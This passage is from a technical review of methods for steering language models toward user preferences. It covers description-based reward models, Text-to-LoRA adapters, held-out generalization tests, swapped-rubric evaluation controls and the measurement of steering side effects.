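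Yu and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with a single new principle and 2,000 prompts. Under the principle, the model should refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that merely look dangerous, and offer gentle alternatives when it refuses. The retrained model wrongly refused slightly fewer harmless requests than one trained the same way on an ordinary reward model, and its refusals were more constructive. This is a single case on a well-studied topic, but it suggests that one paragraph can sometimes replace a new preference dataset.

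Hong and colleagues used ICRM as a training reward for mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. A small model's accuracy on test problems rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with a program that checked the final answer. ICRM lost its lead when λ was 0.5 instead of 0.1, reaching only 50.2%. Correctness in mathematics is also a much clearer standard than most users' preferences.

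In these systems, the reward model has to generalize to the description, and its mistakes can affect the assistant's replies. Suppose it takes the student's line to mean any reply that contains a question, and the half-answer ends with one. Both replies then total 0.7, and each gets a probability of about 0.49. Further training on that reward cannot teach the assistant to prefer one over the other. If the reward model is only used to select replies, the mistake lasts until she rewords the description, but retraining builds it into the assistant. RewardAnything makes such mistakes easier to catch because a developer can check its written reasons and rankings on a few sample replies before training anything.

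### Parameters generated from a description

A description can also produce a parameter change directly, without a new reward. The idea goes back at least to *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021), which noted that paraphrasing a task description may lower performance. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) developed a version for large language models.

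It uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. For a description z, a layer l and a type of parameter matrix m, the hypernetwork h computes

(A, B) = h(f(z), m, l)

where f turns the description into a list of numbers, and A and B are the two small matrices of a LoRA adapter. A single pass produces the whole adapter, about 3.4 million numbers for Mistral 7B Instruct.

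Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 479 tasks with 128 descriptions each, adjusting it so that the language model did well on each task with the generated adapter. They then gave it descriptions of ten benchmarks that were not in training:

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 55.8% |
| Description added to the prompt | 60.6% |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 61.0% |
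| One adapter trained on all the tasks | 66.3% |
| Adapter generated from the description | 67.7% |

The generated adapters beat prompting by about seven points, but most of that lead comes from training on hundreds of tasks, which the prompted model did not receive. The single shared adapter had the same training and gained 10.5 of the generated adapters' 11.9 points without adapting to the description. Adapting to the new description therefore adds about 1.4 points, and even that may be slightly too high because the table reports the best of several trained versions.

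The benchmarks also partly resembled the training data. Most are multiple-choice questions, as is much of that data, and Charakorn and colleagues point out that one closely resembles a training task. Training included no code generation, so the two programming benchmarks are a better test of how the method handles unfamiliar tasks. The generated adapter scored 51.9% on one of them, compared with 48.1% for the shared adapter, and 39.2% on the other, compared with 39.6%. On school mathematics problems, it scored 45.8% and the shared adapter scored 47.5%.

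The researchers also trained a version of the hypernetwork to copy existing adapters rather than to perform well on the tasks. It could reproduce adapters it had seen but failed on new tasks. They suggest this happened because separately trained adapters for two similar tasks can have very different parameters, so similar descriptions don't lead to similar training targets.

All these tests used tasks with right answers rather than preferences. Later work has moved the idea further from benchmarks. *PRISP* (2026), a method for personalizing a model from a few examples, includes Text-to-LoRA in its technical background, and *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to update an agent from a supervisor's verbal feedback.

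In principle, a generated adapter could serve in a soup as the specialist for a missing preference, with its own mixing proportion. The student's line would then add an objective without comparisons, a reward model or further training. But the hypernetwork would have to do more than the benchmarks required, because its adapter would need to fit the description and also mix well with the other specialists.

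If the hypernetwork generates the wrong adapter from the description, the error affects every answer while the adapter is active, and nobody can find it by reading the adapter's millions of parameters. The developer would have to test the adapted model's replies, perhaps with a reward model that takes the same description. A vague description could cause the same error in the hypernetwork and the reward model, so a person should read some of the replies too.

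## What do the held-out tests measure?

Researchers test generalization by leaving something out of training and asking the model for it later. How much they can conclude from a good result depends on what they left out.

| Left out of training | Kind of novelty | Example | Strongest conclusion from a good result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight vectors | New weighting between trained ones | He and colleagues gave MOC random weightings | The model interpolates between trained trade-offs |
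| Combinations | Composition | Jang and colleagues merged three specialists at a time | Preferences learned separately can work together, as far as separate scores can measure |
| A reward | Preference close to some weighting of the axes | Rame and colleagues scored caption models on other metrics | Some mixture serves a reward related to the trained ones |
| Written values | New values, mostly on familiar dimensions | Lee and colleagues gave Janus 921 new system messages | The model handles new descriptions of the kinds it trained on |
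| A whole dimension | Off-axis preference | Yang, Liu and colleagues gave MetaAligner six new objectives | A description can steer a model towards a quality that no training objective covered |

MetaAligner only partly belongs in the last row, because some of its new objectives were similar to ones it was trained on. The conclusions in the last column also assume that the scores measure only steering, but the scores often measure something else as well.

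### Scores limited to the trained axes

Tests of weight vectors mostly rely on reward models for the trained axes. He et al. acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence, but they use reward models as a proxy and describe this as standard practice. They measure hypervolume, Kendall's tau, and diversity, which they calculate as the average distance between the points that different weightings produce.

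All three measures depend only on the average rewards, so they would not change if the assistant replaced the chemistry student's half-answers with leading questions, or if every answer took on a patronizing tone that the reward models did not penalize.

Another weakness of Kendall's tau is that it uses only the order of the points. A model whose helpfulness rises by 0.01 and harmlessness falls by 0.01 at each step gets a perfect 1.0, as does a model that covers the whole front. In the main test by He and colleagues, rewarded soups scored 1.00 on humour and helpfulness and 0.96 on harmlessness and helpfulness. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs, so tau barely separates the two methods.

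The MAESTRO researchers rescored answers with different reward models, but rescoring does not test a new kind of preference, because a second helpfulness model still measures helpfulness. To test whether a model follows a preference it was not trained on, researchers need a way to score that preference or a person who holds it.

### Separating steering from quality

Tests of written values usually give a score for each preference, but that score can also rise because the model's answers are better in general, as the Janus results showed.

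A swapped rubric separates steering from general quality. Suppose the student has a brother who is studying for the same exam and wants the complete answer at once. Two models each write one answer for her and one for him, and a judge scores every answer from 1 to 5 under both users' rubrics. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Answer written for | Student's rubric | Brother's rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
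| Polished | Student | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Polished | Brother | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Steerable | Student | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Steerable | Brother | 2.6 | 4.0 |

The usual test scores each answer only under the rubric of the user it was written for. On this test, the polished model averages 4.3 and the steerable model 4.2, so the polished model scores higher even though it ignores the user descriptions. Under the other user's rubric, the polished model still averages 4.3, but the steerable model drops to 2.7. The difference between the two averages is 0 for the polished model and 1.5 for the steerable one.

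To see what cancels, write s(i, j) for the score of the answer for user i under the rubric of user j. Suppose this score is the sum of the answer's general quality qᵢ, the rubric's leniency lⱼ and a bonus m when i = j. Then

½ · [s(1, 1) + s(2, 2) − s(1, 2) − s(2, 1)] = m

Each quality and each leniency is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave only the bonus for fitting the user. Researchers should still report the ordinary score, because a model can follow a description closely but write badly.

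The control works only if the rubrics reward different things. If both mainly reward accuracy and clarity, even a perfectly steered model will show a small difference in scores. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalized reasoning, has rubrics that would suit a swap. For a user who prefers simple terminology, an answer full of jargon gets a 1 and one in plain language gets a 5. A specialist's rubric would presumably reverse those scores.

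The Janus test set already allows this control, with up to 1,890 pairings of an answer and the scoring guides for a different message.

Several studies from 2026 use related controls. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalized conversation, keeps the answers fixed and changes what the evaluator knows about the user. An evaluator with no profile preferred the answer written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons. This fell to 54.8% when the evaluator had the true profile, and the drop was 57% smaller when the profile was scrambled.

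About 4.4 of the 7.7 points depended on the profile matching the user, and the other 3.3 appeared even with a scrambled profile. The informed evaluator still preferred the unpersonalized answers slightly more than half the time. Length may be part of the reason, since the assistants that shortened their answers most when given a profile tended to do worst.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) predicts how a particular person will judge answers, using examples from that person. As a control, it uses the same number of examples from other people. Without this control, a researcher could mistake the general benefit of having examples for personalization. With only one example, using the person's own gave almost no advantage over using someone else's, but the advantage grew with more examples. The person's own examples gave an advantage for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness.

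Swapping two users' whole profiles may not isolate their tastes, because the users may also write about different subjects. *Less Is Personal* (2026) therefore includes a control that replaces a record in a user's profile with another person's record on similar content.

### Judges with tastes of their own

A judge's biases can distort any of these scores, as GPT-4 Turbo's may have done for Janus. Ghate and colleagues found that reward models and language models acting as judges tended to favour long, confident answers and secular values when they had no information about the user. The model that did best with a full profile chose the user's preferred answer only 42% of the time without one, which is worse than guessing.

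A judge that favors long answers would underrate an assistant that correctly gives short, tentative answers to someone who asked for them. The swapped-rubric control cancels this bias if the judge adds the same bonus for length under every rubric. The control will underestimate steering if the judge's bias partly overrides the rubric, and overestimate it if the judge gives extra credit to answers that merely repeat the user's wishes.

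Using a judge from a different developer can reduce bias toward a style shared within one model family, but both judges can still give longer responses higher scores. Human ratings are a necessary check, especially since human and GPT-4 ratings favored different methods in the Personalized Soups experiment.

### "Unseen" after pretraining

When researchers leave a preference out of fine-tuning, the pretraining data usually still includes examples of it. They may use a new system message to request a bedtime story or a legal disclaimer, but the model has already learned what the words mean.

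In MOC's prompts, a marker for each reward comes before its weight. Before fine-tuning, the model hasn't learned which marker stands for harmlessness or how an answer at 0.3 should differ from one at 0.7. It learns the whole scale during fine-tuning, so a held-out weight tests whether it has learned a smooth scale. A held-out description mostly tests whether fine-tuning has preserved or improved access to something the model had already learned. MAESTRO falls between these cases because its prompts name each objective in words.

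If Janus follows a new message, the cause could be its 197,000 training messages, its pretraining or both. The cause matters for explaining the result, though not for using the model. The natural baseline is Janus's starting model, before the special training, given the same message.

Even that baseline can mislead, because Mistral 7B, the starting model for Janus, had no instruction tuning. It scored only 2.23 out of 5 on the new messages, but it may have encoded their meaning without being able to follow them. A fairer baseline is the version that Lee and colleagues trained on helpful answers with a default message. It scored 3.87, much closer to Janus.

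Researchers could also test a preference that pretraining is unlikely to have covered. For example, they could invent a word for an unusual rule, such as ending every paragraph with the smallest number mentioned in it, and show the model only examples. This would test learning from the prompt more directly, but few users want such rules. For ordinary preferences, researchers testing text instructions can usually claim only that the preferences were unseen in fine-tuning.

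### Changes nobody asked for

Steering a model can give users what they asked for but also change its other behaviour. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes three checks for this. *General specificity* means that the model remains fluent and capable. *Control specificity* means that closely related behaviour stays the same. For example, a model steered to refuse fewer innocent questions should still refuse dangerous ones. *Robust specificity* means that this related behaviour stays the same even on unusual inputs, such as deliberate attacks. Most earlier studies checked only fluency or benchmark performance, and some checked neither.

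In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure unrequested changes in rewritten texts. They score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They calculate the scores with fixed formulas, so the results do not depend on a judge's taste.

Let z₀ be the position of the original text on these scales, z\* the position the user wants and ẑ the position of the rewritten text. The *steering error* is the distance between z\* and ẑ. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

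miscalibration = error along the requested direction / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = error at right angles to it / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model produces a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Formality rose by 0.4 and the straight-line distance between the two texts' scores is 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If we measured only difficulty, we would see that the model made three quarters of the requested change, but we would miss the larger change in formality.

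The main test has 2,048 requests (32 goals for each of 64 texts), and each request changes three of the four attributes. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random choices. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the lowest of any model tested with one attempt per request. Larger models were better at changing the requested attributes by the right amount, but made nearly as many unrequested changes as smaller ones.

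Attributes that usually go together were hard to separate. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for harder text without mentioning formality, the text generally became more formal too. The steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, still had this problem when told to change nothing else.

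Some of these changes may be what the user wanted, since someone who asks for a harder text without mentioning formality might expect it to sound more formal. Requests to move the two attributes in opposite directions therefore provide clearer evidence of a failure.

Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using only difficulty and formality. The average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The original model's orthogonality was low partly because it copied the source text in 13.2% of cases, and copying has no side effects.

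This training used requests to change one attribute at a time, so requests to change both were a test of new combinations. The table shows the average orthogonality on those requests.

| Request | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both attributes in the same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Attributes in opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.005 |

The gap between easier and harder requests shrank mainly because results on the easier ones got worse, while results on the harder ones improved by only 0.013. Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as better independent control of the two attributes, but it is weak evidence that the model learned to combine the changes.

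### A wider check for damage

SteerScope, an evaluation suite from October 2026, also tests for side effects on general abilities and safety. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the suite's 15 metrics to compare 23 steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The methods include prompting, fine-tuning and many kinds of activation steering.

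SteerScope tests whether each method can make the model mention a concept from a list of 500. GPT-4o mini rates how clearly the answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other metrics measure side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the request, mathematical ability, social bias, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests. SteerScope divides each metric's deterioration by that metric's range and averages the eleven results, so a composite score of 0.10 means that the metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their ranges.

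Testing each adjustable method at many strengths is the most useful part of the design. A method can look effective at a high strength and harmless at a low one, so testing a single setting reveals little about the trade-off. On the 9-billion-parameter model, one of the strongest methods, A-PSR, raised concept expression by 1.30 points with a composite side effect of 0.12. No activation steering method produced stronger concept expression than a prompt written by a language model without also causing more side effects. Some of the other methods did reach a stronger effect than prompting, so prompting isn't better for every purpose.

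The composite score depends on how much each metric counts, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried a million random weightings of the eleven metrics. With all weightings equally likely, at least 99.8% of draws for each model had no other method that beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. With most of the weight on a few metrics, the share fell to 88.6% for the smaller model and 92.1% for the larger one.

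Side effects can also grow when a method is applied to new inputs. In a test on the smaller model, Yang, Jiang and colleagues switched the requests from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Concept expression changed little for most methods, but 11 of the 13 methods reduced relevance more than they had in English. In a held-out test that measured only concept expression, most of these results would have counted as successful generalization.

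SteerScope is a limited guide to personal preferences. Its prompts tell the model to bring in the concept even if it seems out of context, so some of the lost relevance comes from following the instruction. The tests also cover one concept at a time, not a user's priorities. SteerScope cites earlier work as evidence that its judge is reliable. In that work, five people each rated 30 answers, and agreement was modest both between the language model and the people (a correlation of 0.58) and among the people themselves (0.57).

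Even a test with eleven metrics can miss the attribute that changes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. Side effects were common, and often steering one behaviour changed a second while steering the second did not change the first. Similarity between behaviours did not explain the pattern. Researchers who monitor only the attributes that seem related to the target may therefore miss some side effects.

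We can also compare methods at the same overall amount of disturbance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures side effects by a KL divergence, K, and compares steering directions at equal K. For small pushes, K grows with the square of the steering strength, so the paper interpolates linearly in √K between measurements. If a method has an effect of 0.10 at K = 0.001 and 0.20 at K = 0.004, its estimated effect at K = 0.00225 is 0.15. A KL divergence between a model's outputs with and without steering can reflect changes in attributes nobody thought to list, but it does not show whether those changes are harmful.

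### A matched comparison

None of the experiments in the opening table compares weight vectors and text instructions on equal terms for a preference that neither system was trained on. A researcher could make that comparison by training two models from the same base model, on the same requests, answers and comparisons, with the same computing budget. The weight-steered model would learn from reward scores, and the text-steered model from written descriptions of the same qualities.

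Suppose the data cover helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity, humour and teaching by questions. The researcher removes teaching by questions from both systems, so the weight-steered model gets no reward model for it and the text-steered model gets no message that mentions or paraphrases it. The researcher then checks whether some weighting of the other four rewards can predict which replies people prefer as teaching. If it predicts 80% of their choices, the other four dimensions largely capture the preference. If it does no better than 50%, the preference is a real test of generalization beyond those four dimensions.

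At test time, both systems need the same information about the user. A sentence tells a text-steered model much more than a weight vector can, and fifteen comparisons may reveal tastes that the user never put into words. The fairest solution is to test both systems with both kinds of feedback:

| System | One sentence from the user | Fifteen comparisons from the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight-steered | A language model translates the sentence into weights | A statistical fit to the choices sets the weights |
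| Text-steered | The sentence goes into the system message | The comparisons go into the prompt as examples |

If the text-steered model does better when given the sentence but not when given the comparisons, its advantage depends on having the preference in words. If it does better with both, the limitation is more likely to be in the weights.

Each system also needs a version trained with the missing dimension, to show how well it could have done. One can then calculate

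share recovered = (held-out version − unsteered model) / (fully trained version − unsteered model)

Suppose 20% of the unsteered model's replies satisfy people who want to learn through questions, and full training with either method raises this to 80%. If the held-out versions reach 26% with weights and 62% with text, they recover 10% and 70% of the 60-point gain. This ratio becomes unstable when full training barely helps. Yang, Jiang and colleagues use a similar ratio for new languages and leave out methods whose gain in English is below 0.1.

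Another baseline is an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the base model, which gets the user's sentence in its prompt but wasn't trained on varied descriptions. If this baseline satisfies people 60% of the time and the text-steered model satisfies them 62% of the time, training on varied descriptions added only 2 points, and most of the text-steered model's success came from abilities it already had.

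The judges should be people who have the preference, and they should not know which system wrote each reply. *Less Is Personal* asks its human judges separately whether an answer does the task, whether it fits the user's style, and which answer they prefer overall. The same questions would show whether a reply teaches well but gets the chemistry wrong. Each judge should also rate some replies steered for somebody else, as a swapped-rubric control.

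The study would need about 200 decided comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, and more if each person contributes several. It would also have to remove each of the other dimensions in turn, because a model that can teach by asking questions without specific training might be unable to tell a joke.
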